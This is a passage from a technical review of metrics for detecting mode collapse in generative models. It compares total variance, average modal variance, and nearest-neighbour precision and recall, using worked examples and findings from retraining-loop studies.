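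RE does not measure shrinkage alone, though, because entropy also depends on the number of modes. Halving the standard deviation of every mode on the grid gives an RE of 2 log ½, or −1.39. Keeping four intact modes gives log(4/25), or −1.83. RCE separates the two cases: by its exact definition, it is 1.6 for the shrunken modes and more than 70 for the dropped ones. (The nearest-neighbour estimate makes this difference smaller, because it uses the logarithm of a distance.)

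The overlap matters less for image features. In a 1,000-dimensional space, halving all the distances lowers RE by about 690, while removing 900 of 1,000 equally common classes lowers it by only 2.3. This explains why RE stayed nearly constant when Fox and colleagues removed 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a set of generated images.

### Why the method stops at natural images

For photographs, an evaluator can identify modes with a clustering algorithm, but the number of clusters then affects the result. The table below shows A for the grid under three divisions: 25 clusters, five clusters that each cover a whole column, and one cluster for everything. The average leaves out empty clusters.

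| Division | Real data | All 25 modes, shrunk to points | Middle row only | Top and bottom rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 columns | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 1 cluster | 4.02 | 4.00 | 2.02 | 6.02 |

With 25 clusters, A detects the shrunken modes but misses the loss of four rows out of five. Using five clusters reveals that loss, but A then hardly changes when the modes shrink. The five-cluster version also doubles when the model keeps only the top and bottom rows, even though 15 modes are lost. The experimenter knows that 25 is the right number of clusters for the grid, but photographs have no right number, because a cluster of dogs can be divided further by breed, pose or background.

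Class labels set the number of groups but have the same problem as the five columns. A class usually contains several smaller modes, so its variance includes the distances between them and can rise when typical members disappear, just as total variance can. More broadly, Duym, Mogrovejo and Anwar (2025) argue in *Quantifying Generative Stability* that existing tests for mode collapse rely on synthetic data or Stacked MNIST and are inadequate for more complex real-world data.

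### Tasks designed to have countable modes

In some tasks, the designer can define the modes in advance. ModeBench, the benchmark in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, consists of problems with several correct answers and a program that checks an answer and identifies its mode. In one task, the model completes the colouring of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and each valid colouring is a mode. The easiest level has 4 to 12 modes per problem. In another task, the model writes a short Python function that returns a divisor for each of several numbers, and the mode is the list of divisors. Those problems have 16 to 1,512 modes at the easiest level.

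OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at the harder colouring problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even after 512 attempts at each Python problem, the model had found an average of between one and four modes out of several hundred. The checking program treats all answers in a mode as equivalent, so there is no variance to compute within these modes, and the benchmark measures only mode dropping and imbalance.

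The result depends on how finely the designer divides the answers into modes. The study tested a training method that stores one example of each mode the model finds and keeps practising all of them equally. On the second level of the Python task, it added 0.43 distinct modes per eight answers, but only 0.08 when the researchers counted a divisor and its partner (such as 3 and 6 for 18) as the same mode. On the third level, this coarser definition reduced the gain from 0.42 to zero. With a prompt that gave the model less guidance, the gains under the coarser definition were 0.56 and 0.50.

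## Computing precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Average modal variance requires a list of modes, which photographs don't come with. Recall can be computed without one by checking, for each real sample, whether the model could have produced something similar.

### The ideal definitions

Write P for the distribution of the real data, Q for the distribution of the generated data, and supp for support. Then

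precision = Q(supp P) and recall = P(supp Q).

Precision is the probability that a random generated sample lies in the support of the real data, and recall is the probability that a random real sample lies in the support of the generated data. Swapping the real and generated distributions swaps the two values. Together they can therefore distinguish a model that generates samples outside the real data's support from one that misses part of that support, which FID cannot do.

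Of the three earlier models that mishandle sevens, the one that never makes a seven has an ideal recall of 0.9, because sevens make up a tenth of the real digits. The one that keeps making the same seven also scores about 0.9, because nearly all real sevens lie outside the small region it covers. The one that makes too few sevens, but varied ones, has a recall of 1. All three have a precision of 1 if their images are realistic.

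### The 2018 version

Sajjadi and colleagues, who brought precision and recall to generative models, thought two numbers were too few. If P and Q share a support but spread their probability over it differently, an evaluator can blame the model for covering some of the data too thinly or for producing too much of the rest. They therefore defined a curve. Q has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ satisfies

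P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here μ is what the two distributions have in common, ν_P is the part of the real data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the output that does not belong. Different choices of μ give different pairs. If the data fall into a finite number of cells c, the best pairs are

α(t) = Σ min(t·P(c), Q(c)) and β(t) = α(t)/t,

for every t between 0 and infinity. At t = 1, both equal the total probability that P and Q share. As t grows, α rises to Q(supp P), and as t shrinks, β rises to P(supp Q). The ideal precision and recall are therefore the two ends of the curve.

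The curve can distinguish between models that have the same FID. Sajjadi and colleagues plotted it for two MNIST GANs with equal FID. The GAN that made only some of the digits had higher precision at recalls below about 0.6, while the GAN that made poor images of all ten digits had higher precision at recalls above that.

To divide the images into cells, the method pools the real and generated images and sorts their Inception features into 20 clusters with the k-means algorithm. It then compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters.

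Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* that this step goes wrong when a model packs its samples tightly together. Suppose a model produces 50,000 flawless but nearly identical faces. They will probably form their own cluster, with few real faces in it, say 10 out of 50,000. The curve then reaches a precision of 1 only at a recall of 0.0002. If the cluster contained no real faces, precision would be 0. The summary score that Sajjadi and colleagues recommended for precision is the largest value of 65/(64/α + 1/β) along the curve, which is 0.013 in this example, although every face is realistic. Using fewer clusters reduces the problem, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that it also makes recall too high.

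Clustering can also hide a real difference between two sets of images. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) compared two sets of photographs, each drawn from 80 ImageNet classes, and varied the share of classes they had in common. Maximum precision and recall should both have equalled that share. With only 20 clusters, photographs of different classes were grouped together, and the curves greatly overstated the overlap. In another test, about 60% of the faces in one set were female, while the other set had only female faces. Recall should have stopped sharply at 0.6, but changing the number of clusters never produced that sharp cutoff. Simon and colleagues kept the precision-recall curve but replaced the clusters with a trained classifier.

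### The 2019 algorithm

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimated only the two ends of the precision-recall curve. Their method estimates the support of each set, real and generated, separately.

1. Draw n real samples and n generated samples.
2. Turn each image into a feature vector with a pretrained network. Call the real set X and the generated set Y. (For a mixture of Gaussians, the raw coordinates will do.)
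3. For each point s, find the distance r(s) to its k-th nearest neighbour within its own set, not counting s itself.
4. Put a ball of radius r(s) around each point. The union of the balls around X is the estimated support of the real data, and the union of the balls around Y is the estimated support of the generated data.
5. Test every point of each set for membership in the other set's support.

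The membership test is

f(z, S) = 1 if ‖z − s‖ ≤ r(s) for at least one s in S, and 0 otherwise,

and the two measures are

precision = (1/n) Σ f(y, X) and recall = (1/n) Σ f(x, Y),

where the first sum runs over the generated points y and the second over the real points x.

The test uses the radius computed for the ball's centre, not for the point being tested. For recall, the spacing of the generated samples therefore determines the size of each ball, whereas coverage uses the radius around each real sample. The balls are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse, so there is no need to choose one distance for the whole space. The sets need to be the same size because the balls shrink as a set grows. Unlike total variance, precision and recall don't depend on the units, since rescaling all the features by the same factor scales the distances and the radii equally.

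The number k is small. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 3, and *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), a study of models trained on their own output, used 4. Most of the computation is spent calculating the distances between all pairs of points. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, the whole calculation took Kynkäänniemi and colleagues about eight minutes on one graphics processor, twice as long as FID.

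### Six points by hand

Suppose the real samples are 0, 0.1, 5, 5.1, 10 and 10.1, which form three modes of two points each. The model has lost the mode at 10 and produces 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 5.02, 5.05 and 5.12. With k = 1, the ball around each point extends to the nearest other point in the same set.

Every real point is 0.1 from its nearest real neighbour, so the balls around the real points cover the intervals from −0.1 to 0.2, from 4.9 to 5.2 and from 9.9 to 10.2. All six generated points lie in these intervals, so precision is 6/6 = 1.

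Recall uses the generated balls:

| Generated point | Radius | Interval covered | Real points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | none |
| 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 5.02 | 0.03 | 4.99 to 5.05 | 5 |
| 5.05 | 0.03 | 5.02 to 5.08 | none |
| 5.12 | 0.07 | 5.05 to 5.19 | 5.1 |

Four of the six real points lie in at least one interval. The points at 10 and 10.1 lie in none, so recall is 4/6, or 0.67.

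With k = 3, recall would wrongly be 1. Each surviving mode has only three generated points, so a point's third nearest neighbour has to come from the other surviving mode. The ball around 5.12 would then have a radius of 5 and reach 10.12, which would include both lost points. So k must be smaller than the number of generated points in each surviving mode.

### Why the position of the lost mode doesn't matter

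Let wᵢ be the share of the real data in mode i, and let ρᵢ be the fraction of that mode's real samples that lie inside generated balls. Then

recall = Σ wᵢρᵢ.

If the model drops mode j and no ball from another mode reaches it, ρⱼ becomes 0 and recall falls by wⱼ times the previous value of ρⱼ. This formula does not include the mode's distance from the overall mean, which determined whether total variance rose or fell.

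In the six-point example, the real data have a total variance of 16.67. Losing the mode at 10 lowers total variance to 6.25. If the model instead lost the mode at 5 and kept the one at 10, total variance would rise to 25. Recall is 4/6 in both cases. On the grid of 25 modes, the model that kept four modes and left total variance unchanged has an ideal recall of 4/25, or 0.16. The model that kept two opposite corners and doubled total variance has an ideal recall of 0.08. (These values treat each mode as a separate cloud with an edge.)

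Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested precision and recall on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. The real data had five modes. The hypothetical model covered between one and ten modes, starting with the five real ones and then adding five that were not in the real data. With 20,000 samples from each distribution, recall matched the fraction of real modes covered, so it was 0.4 when the model covered two of the five. Beyond five modes, recall stayed at 1 and precision fell, reaching 0.5 at ten modes, when half of the model's modes were spurious.

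With real models the fall only roughly equals the lost share, partly because ρⱼ is usually below 1 to begin with. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared two batches of images made by the same model with the same settings and measured precision and recall of 0.73 and 0.74, whereas *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* gives the usual expectation that both should be perfect for identical distributions. The samples that would have gone to the lost mode also go to the surviving ones instead, where the extra density shrinks the balls.

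Rare modes are still hard to detect. Losing a class that makes up 0.1% of the data lowers recall by at most 0.001. This is smaller than the standard error from the choice of real samples alone, which is about 0.002 with 50,000 real samples and a recall near 0.5.

Precision doesn't fall when the model loses a mode, because the balls around the real samples depend only on the real data and the remaining generated samples are still inside them. Precision can even rise if the model generated the lost mode poorly.

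### Why recall needs precision beside it

A model can get perfect recall with unrealistic samples. Suppose that in the six-point example it produced −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5. The ball around each generated point would have a radius of 5, and together the balls would cover all the real points. Recall would be 1, but precision would be 0 because no generated point is near a real one.

The opposite failure occurs when a model puts two points close to the centre of each mode, at 0.045 and 0.055, 5.045 and 5.055, and 10.045 and 10.055. All six lie inside the real balls, so precision is 1. But the balls around the generated points have a radius of 0.01 and contain no real points, so recall is 0, even though no mode is missing. Recall detects this within-mode shrinkage but doesn't distinguish it from mode dropping. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the real samples that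 lie outside the generated balls. The model has probably dropped a mode if these samples come from one kind of image, or narrowed its modes if they come from the edges of every kind.

Sampling bias has the same effect, but milder. Precision rises because malformed images disappear, and recall falls because the samples cover a smaller region. The sampling setting therefore can't explain a fall in both.

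### Two tests on StyleGAN

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used that trade-off to test the algorithm. StyleGAN, a GAN that they trained on a collection of face photographs called FFHQ, turns a random vector w into a face. Truncation, the usual form of sampling bias for this model, pulls each vector towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the model samples normally, and at ψ = 0 it uses only the average vector. Since ψ multiplies the standard deviation of the vectors, ψ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.25 in the notation of Alemohammad and colleagues.

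At ψ = 0, recall was zero and precision was high. As ψ rose towards 1, precision fell and recall increased, as expected. With the 2018 method, both precision and recall increased as ψ rose, which would mean that truncation makes faces less realistic. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected that truncated faces had formed clusters with no real faces in them. This hypothesis fits the way the method works.

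Sykes and colleagues argue instead that precision at ψ = 0 should be 0, because a distribution concentrated on one image shares no probability with the spread-out distribution of real faces. They give the example of a model that always outputs the same picture of a dog, measured against images of pure random noise. The dog is a possible draw from the noise but not a typical one, so perfect precision would be absurd. When they repeated the test with StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, the 2019 precision was again high under strong truncation with most choices of features. Coverage with the roles of the two sets reversed, and their own neighbour-based estimate, both gave 0 at ψ = 0.

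Their argument is sound if precision is meant to measure how much the two distributions overlap, but the 2019 behaviour is more useful for detecting mode collapse. A repeated face can still be realistic, and a measure that gave it zero precision would make a loss of variety look like a loss of quality.

In the second test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four StyleGAN setups with different amounts of truncation and training:

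| Setup | Images | 2019 precision and recall | 2018 method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good, but alike in pose, colour and background | High precision, low recall | Lowest precision of the four | Poor |
| B | More varied, slightly less good | Lower precision, higher recall | Almost perfect | Close to D |
| C | More varied again, with hats and sunglasses, but some distorted faces | Lower precision, higher recall | Almost perfect | Clearly the best |
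| D | Still varied, but nearly all of low quality | Much lower precision, recall kept | Almost perfect | Close to B |

The comparison of B and D is the most informative. B makes good faces with somewhat less variety, while almost every face from D is broken. The two have about the same FID, but precision clearly distinguishes them. The inventors of the measure chose the setups to illustrate its behaviour and judged the images themselves, so this is a demonstration rather than a blind trial. Still, the differences between the images are large enough to show that a method that rates D as almost perfect has clearly failed.

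### The mode collapse region

To justify using only the two ends of the curve, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues pointed to a formal definition of mode collapse in *PacGAN* (2017), which proposes training GANs on several samples at a time. According to that definition, P and Q exhibit (ε, δ)-mode collapse, with 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1, if there is a region S such that

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε.

Mode collapse at a pair (ε, δ) means that some region S holds at least a share δ of the real data but receives at most a share ε of the generated samples. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0, the model has dropped at least a tenth of the real data. The definition requires no list of modes, because S can be any region. Plotting every such pair and filling in the gaps between them gives the mode collapse region, with ε on the horizontal axis and δ on the vertical.

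The upper boundary of this region runs from (0, 1 − recall) to (precision, 1), so its endpoints give both recall and precision. At ε = 0, S must avoid the support of Q, so it can hold at most a fraction 1 − recall of the real data. At δ = 1, S must contain all the real data, so the smallest fraction of generated samples it can hold is the precision.

*PacGAN* illustrates the mode collapse region with real data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model spreads its samples evenly between 0.2 and 1, so it misses a fifth of the data. The other covers the whole interval, but with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both models share 0.8 of their probability with the real data, so this overlap doesn't distinguish them. The mode collapse region does, because the interval from 0 to 0.2 holds 20% of the real data but none of the first model's samples and 12% of the second's. Recall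 also distinguishes them, at 0.8 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The second model gets a perfect score despite its mode imbalance because the score uses only the two ends of the boundary, and the imbalance shows only between them. On the 2018 curve, the same model reaches a recall of 1 only at a precision of 0.6. Simon and colleagues showed that the two plots agree because both describe, in different coordinates, the error rates of the best possible classifier for telling real samples from generated ones.

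Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the same limitation of recall in StyleGAN. They replaced a random subset of the latent vectors with the average vector, so that the model produced the average face far too often. Precision rose, and recall also rose slightly, which they attributed to the way the balls estimate the support when samples are sparser. This kind of truncation looked considerably worse when they plotted FID in place of recall. They concluded that recall measures only the extent of a distribution.

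Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) raise a more basic objection about distributions with unbounded support in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*. They consider two Gaussians of equal width and move one away from the other. A Gaussian density is never zero, so the ideal precision and recall stay at 1 however far apart the Gaussians are. The measured values fall as the distance grows, which earlier researchers had treated as a success. Sykes and colleagues argue that the ideal values carry little information and the algorithm estimates them badly, and that these two flaws cancel out.

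Measured recall is still useful, even though the theoretical criticism is correct. A finite set of balls cannot cover the far tails of a Gaussian, so recall in practice measures how much of the real data lies where the model produces samples in noticeable numbers. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know than the ideal value. However, the result depends on n, k and the spacing of the samples as well as on P and Q, so two recalls are comparable only if the evaluator computed them in the same way.

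## Comparing the three measures on models retrained on their own output

Unlike recall, total variance depends on where a lost mode was. How much this matters in practice depends on how models lose their modes. Alemohammad and colleagues tracked recall, total variance and average modal variance through a long, fully synthetic loop. Their comparison is the main evidence for preferring recall, although it takes up less than a page of an appendix.

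### The 25-mode experiment

The real data came from the two-dimensional, 25-mode distribution in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*. Alemohammad and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to it and ran the loop for 2,000 generations without sampling bias. Their plots of the fitted mixture after 1, 200 and 2,000 generations show the modes disappearing gradually.

Three more plots show that recall and average modal variance tracked the loss of modes more smoothly than total variance did. Alemohammad and colleagues preferred recall to average modal variance for the practical reason that it also works when nobody can count the modes, as with photographs. The experiment is evidence against total variance, but it does not show that recall is more accurate than average modal variance.

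The experiment is also small. It covers one toy distribution and one type of model, and its results are shown as curves without a table of values. In the appendix, Alemohammad and colleagues did not state how many samples each generation used or whether the curves average several runs. They also did not plot the number of surviving modes, so readers have to use three snapshots to judge how well each curve follows the loss. They did not test coverage or any other alternative to recall. They also did not state what value they used for a mode with no samples, which can determine whether average modal variance detects a lost mode.

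Working out the mechanism separately, though, supports much of the paper's verdict. The axes of the paper's plots reach about 4 for total variance and 0.02 for average modal variance. The hypothetical grid of 25 modes has values of 4.02 and 0.02, so it is a reasonable stand-in.

### How modes vanish by chance

The following derivation is idealised. Suppose that the centres and widths of the modes never change, and that only their weights do. Each generation draws N samples from the current model and uses the observed shares as the next model's weights. If nᵢ samples land in mode i, then

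nᵢ ~ Binomial(N, wᵢ) and wᵢ′ = nᵢ/N.

The expected new weight equals the old one, so retraining has no bias against any mode. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about rare words in a language model retrained on its own text. But a mode whose weight reaches zero cannot return, because the next model gets no samples of it to learn from. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that every weight eventually reaches 0 or 1, and that a mode with starting weight w disappears with probability 1 − w. Each of the grid's 25 modes therefore has a 96% chance of eventually disappearing.

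The number of surviving modes can fall but never rise. The same is true of ideal recall, which here is the share of the real data that belongs to surviving modes.

Between-mode variance B behaves differently. It can be written as a sum over pairs of modes:

B = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

For two different modes, the expected value of wᵢ′wⱼ′ is (1 − 1/N)wᵢwⱼ. The factor arises because two draws from the new model have a 1/N chance of tracing back to the same sample, in which case they belong to the same mode. The terms with i = j are zero, so

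E[B′] = (1 − 1/N)B, and after t generations E[Bₜ] = (1 − 1/N)ᵗB₀.

With N = 1,000, the factor after 2,000 generations is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. It doesn't depend on the number of modes or their positions. The number of surviving modes falls much faster at first:

| Generation | Modes left, on average | Ideal recall, on average | B as a share of its starting value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
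| 0 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

(The counts of modes use a standard approximation from population genetics that traces samples back to their ancestors. As a check, a lower bound proved by Suresh and colleagues gives an average of at least eight modes at generation 200.)

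Half the modes are gone after about 120 generations, while B takes almost 700 to halve. An evaluator who saw that total variance had fallen by 18% would probably not guess that two thirds of the modes had disappeared.

Those are averages, and a single run can differ greatly from them. On the grid, B is expected to fall by 0.004 in the first generation, but the random change in that generation has a standard deviation of about 0.075, almost 20 times as large. The random changes accumulate, so B could easily be higher after 200 generations than at the start. By generation 2,000, about 60% of runs have only one mode left and a B of exactly zero. In the rest, B averages a little over a third of its starting value. In a single run, total variance therefore rises and falls, while ideal recall falls in steps and never rises. This is probably why Alemohammad and colleagues found recall smoother.

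### Narrowing modes

The actual experiment refitted the centres and widths as well as the weights, so the modes could also narrow. Suppose S modes still have samples and all have the same internal variance v. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance of a mode by dividing by nᵢ, which gives (1 − 1/nᵢ)v on average. Weighting each mode by its share nᵢ/N and adding them up gives an expected within-mode variance of

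E[W′] = (1 − S/N)W.

With 25 modes and 1,000 samples, W falls by 2.5% per generation and would halve in about 28 generations, long before half the modes had disappeared. Total variance still falls by only 0.1% per generation, because most of the variance lost from W is added to B. Each refitted centre lands slightly away from the old one, so the centres spread out.

Narrowing would lower average modal variance early in the loop even if no mode disappeared, whether or not the evaluator skips empty modes. It also lowers recall. The smooth decline of both measures may therefore reflect narrowing as much as the disappearance of modes. This makes the curves weak evidence of how well either measure counts modes, though that doesn't matter to someone who wants to detect any loss of diversity.

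A two-mode mixture studied by Suresh and colleagues separates the two effects. Its modes are centred at −μ and μ, both have variance σ², and each always has half the weight, so neither can disappear. The total variance is μ² + σ², and under maximum likelihood its expected value stays the same in every generation. Yet all variety within the modes disappears because σ goes to zero, which Suresh and colleagues proved for a close approximation to the maximum likelihood estimator.

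### The proof that a single Gaussian collapses

Variance is the right measure for a single Gaussian. Alemohammad and colleagues studied a setting where each generation draws n samples from N(μ, λΣ), where λ is the sampling bias, and the mean and unbiased sample covariance of those samples become the parameters of the next model. They proved that Σ converges to zero with probability 1, even without sampling bias.

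The proof follows the trace of Σ, which is the total variance V. From one generation to the next,

Vₜ = λyₜVₜ₋₁,

where yₜ is a random factor that is never negative and has an average of 1. With λ = 1, the argument runs as follows.

1. V is never negative, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By a theorem of Doob's, such a sequence must converge to some finite limit.
2. The factors yₜ do not settle down to 1. The chance that yₜ differs from 1 by more than some fixed amount never drops below a certain positive level, so such factors keep occurring for ever.
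3. A sequence that keeps being multiplied by factors well away from 1 can converge only if its limit is zero.

Since V is the sum of the variances along all axes, each variance must go to zero too. Choosing λ below 1 speeds up the collapse.

V goes to zero in every run, but its expected value never changes because a few runs with a very large V keep the average up. If each generation multiplied V by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor would be 1, but one step of each kind would leave V at 0.75 of its starting value.

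The theorem gives no speed. Suresh and colleagues supplied one for a one-dimensional Gaussian:

P(σₜ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) exp(−t/(4n − 1)).

The number of generations needed for a given collapse therefore grows roughly in proportion to n. With n = 1,000, the variance in a typical run is still about 0.135 of its starting value after 2,000 generations. (The match with the earlier figure for B is a coincidence of the two settings: that figure was an average over runs, and this one describes the median run.)

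This is consistent with the finding that total variance is a poor early detector for data with many modes. Total variance also goes to zero eventually in such a mixture, because chance removes all modes but one, B becomes zero, and the last mode then shrinks like any other single Gaussian. But most modes are gone by the time total variance is reliably low, and an evaluator needs a warning before then.

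### Networks and added real data

Geneticists call the resampling of weights the Wright–Fisher model, which describes how gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) measured how far trained networks depart from it. Two small sequence models assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. An image autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, concentrated on its most common modes and lost variety faster than predicted. Trained on MNIST and then on its own output, it went from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations.

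The rule that a lost mode cannot return does not strictly hold for networks that spread probability. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) raises a related objection for images, which is that a generator works in an almost continuous space and can still produce combinations of pixels missing from its training data. The idealised model is therefore better used to explain why modes disappear than to predict when they will.

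Gilestro also found that counting surviving modes understates the damage in networks of the spreading kind, which can keep every mode but in badly wrong proportions. Recall has the same weakness. For these networks, Gilestro used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the model, which was possible because the true probabilities were known.

Adding real data to each generation prevents complete collapse, but it also shows how much an aggregate measure can miss. Gilestro measured diversity as the probability that two samples belong to different modes. If all the mode centres are equally far apart, this is proportional to B. When each generation's training set includes m real samples among many generated ones, diversity settles at about

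2m/(2m + 1)

of its value in the real data. Ten real samples per generation are enough to keep 95%, however large the rest of the training set is.

Keeping the individual modes is much harder. A mode that makes up 0.1% of the data has only a 1% chance of appearing among ten real samples. Suppose the real data had 1,000 equally common modes, all equally far apart, and each generation trained on 990 generated samples and ten real ones. Diversity in Gilestro's sense and B would both stay at about 95%. But by the usual approximation for this model, fewer than 80 of the 1,000 modes would be present at any one time, so ideal recall would be below 0.08.

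### The loop with faces and digits

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran fully synthetic loops on images, measuring FID as well as precision and recall with k = 5. For faces, they trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 FFHQ photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. For digits, they trained a diffusion model, conditioned on the digit label, on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They trained each later model from scratch on the same number of images generated by the previous model.

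Without sampling bias, precision and recall both fell steadily within five generations. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. In a two-dimensional map of the digits, the ten clusters drifted away from the real ones and eventually merged. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible. Recall fell here largely because the samples no longer resembled real digits. The fall in precision distinguishes this problem from that of a model that makes good digits of too few kinds.

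With sampling bias, precision held steady or rose, while recall fell faster than it did without the bias. The digits stayed realistic, but each of the ten clusters contracted until recall reached zero. All ten digit classes remained, so counting classes would not have detected this severe shrinkage within modes. FID rose both with and without sampling bias, so it did not distinguish between the two failures.

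The strength of the bias can't be compared across these models, because Alemohammad and colleagues defined λ differently for each. For the faces, λ is the truncation parameter ψ, which they set to 0.7. The equivalent value in a Gaussian model would be 0.49. For the digits, λ is 1/(1 + w), where w is the strength of the diffusion model's guidance, and they used λ = 0.5.

Other loops gave similar results for recall. The precision and recall of a different type of GAN, trained on MNIST, fell steadily over 100 generations. Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed StyleGAN2's decline but did not stop it. Adding enough new real data in each generation could stop it.

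These experiments show that recall responds to a loss of variety in images, and that precision helps explain the response. The experiments don't show that recall does better than total variance on images, because Alemohammad and colleagues did not report total variance for images.

Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 loop partly fills that gap. Total variance (the trace of the covariance) fell only slightly over the generations, while the average distance from each generated image to its nearest neighbour fell almost exponentially and was small after ten generations. The images clustered much like the two-mode mixture, whose modes narrow while total variance stays the same. This is good evidence that total variance reacts too slowly on images as well. Shi and colleagues did not compute recall, so the result supports nearest-neighbour measures in general rather than recall specifically.

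### Theories based on variance, and loops where variance rises

Much of the theory of model collapse still uses variance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) uses Gaussians to analyse the collapse of a fully synthetic loop, which it characterises by shrinking variance and the loss of the distribution's tails. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) attributes half of the information lost under a Gaussian model to drift in the estimated mean and half to contraction of the estimated variance. It also proves that estimating the variance from data doubles the rate of degradation compared with knowing it in advance.

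Those results are useful, but they apply to single Gaussians, which are popular because the mathematics is tractable. A single Gaussian cannot lose one mode out of 25, so they don't justify using variance as a detector for data with many modes. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* is closer to the problem because it analyses mixtures and tracks the loss of variance within modes as the model retrains on its own output.

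Variance does not always fall when a model gets clearly worse. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned two pretrained models on their own output, using 1,000 examples from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. They measured variance in the feature space of CLIP, a network that represents both images and text as vectors.

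For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions, variance fell about four times as fast as during fine-tuning on real images, and background details disappeared. For BLIP-2, which writes captions for images, variance rose steadily. By the tenth generation, its vocabulary on the test images was about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) larger than after fine-tuning on human captions. But the captions became less grammatical, and their scores for overlap with human captions dropped sharply. Much of the extra variety came from errors, so an evaluator who relied on variance would have wrongly concluded that the captions were improving in diversity.

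Hu and colleagues suggest that the varied images pull the captions towards greater variance, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The captioning model also described the same real images in every generation, whereas a model in a fully synthetic loop has no real images to work from. The result therefore shows that falling variance is not a universal sign of collapse, but it is weaker evidence about how unconditional image generators behave.

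Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) give a second counterexample in *Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*. They retrained a diffusion model on a ten-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, with a fixed share of fresh real data in each generation. The distribution stayed stable for 20 generations with 90% fresh data, but with 10% the samples spread out more and more instead of contracting. They tracked the divergence between the generated and real distributions rather than the variance, but samples that scatter this way would normally raise total variance.

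### How each measure responds

The retraining loops change a model's output in three ways, often at the same time: modes disappear, modes narrow, and samples drift away from the real data. The table shows how each measure responds to each change alone. It assumes many well-separated modes, enough samples in each, and constant mode width unless otherwise noted. If recall falls while precision holds, the model has probably dropped or narrowed its modes, and average modal variance can distinguish the two if a list of modes exists. If precision also falls, drift is more likely.

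| Change in the model | Precision | Recall | Total variance | Average modal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some modes disappear | Little change | Falls by roughly their share of the real data | Rises, falls or stays the same, depending on where they were | No change if the evaluator skips empty modes; falls if they count as zero |
| Modes narrow around their centres | Holds or rises | Falls, to zero in extreme cases | Falls slightly | Falls sharply |
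| Modes drift away from the real data | Falls | Falls | No change if all modes move together; otherwise rises or falls | Little change until modes merge or samples land in the wrong group |

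## Using recall on natural images, where modes cannot be counted

Photographs have no single correct division into modes. Average modal variance depends on the division the evaluator chooses, but recall does not.

### Why recall needs no list of modes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compute recall by applying a yes-or-no test to each real image in a reference set, so the set stands in for the unknown modes. A mode that holds 2% of the data supplies about 1,000 of 50,000 reference images, even if nobody has identified it. If the model drops the mode, those images fail the test.

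Recall can be computed without identifying modes, even though the earlier formula, recall = Σ wᵢρᵢ, is written in terms of them. If nᵢ of the n reference images belong to mode i and cᵢ of those pass, then wᵢ = nᵢ/n and ρᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ. Each product is cᵢ/n, so the sum is the total number of passes divided by n. Regrouping the images changes the terms but not the total. The variance within clusters does depend on the grouping, because redrawing a cluster moves its centre.

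However, recall depends heavily on the reference set. It can't detect the loss of anything missing from that set, and it weights each kind of image by how common it is there. ImageNet lists almost a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, so a model that dropped every dog could lose nearly 0.1 of recall, while one that dropped every lemon, which is a single class, would lose about 0.001 at most.

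### Why rare modes barely register

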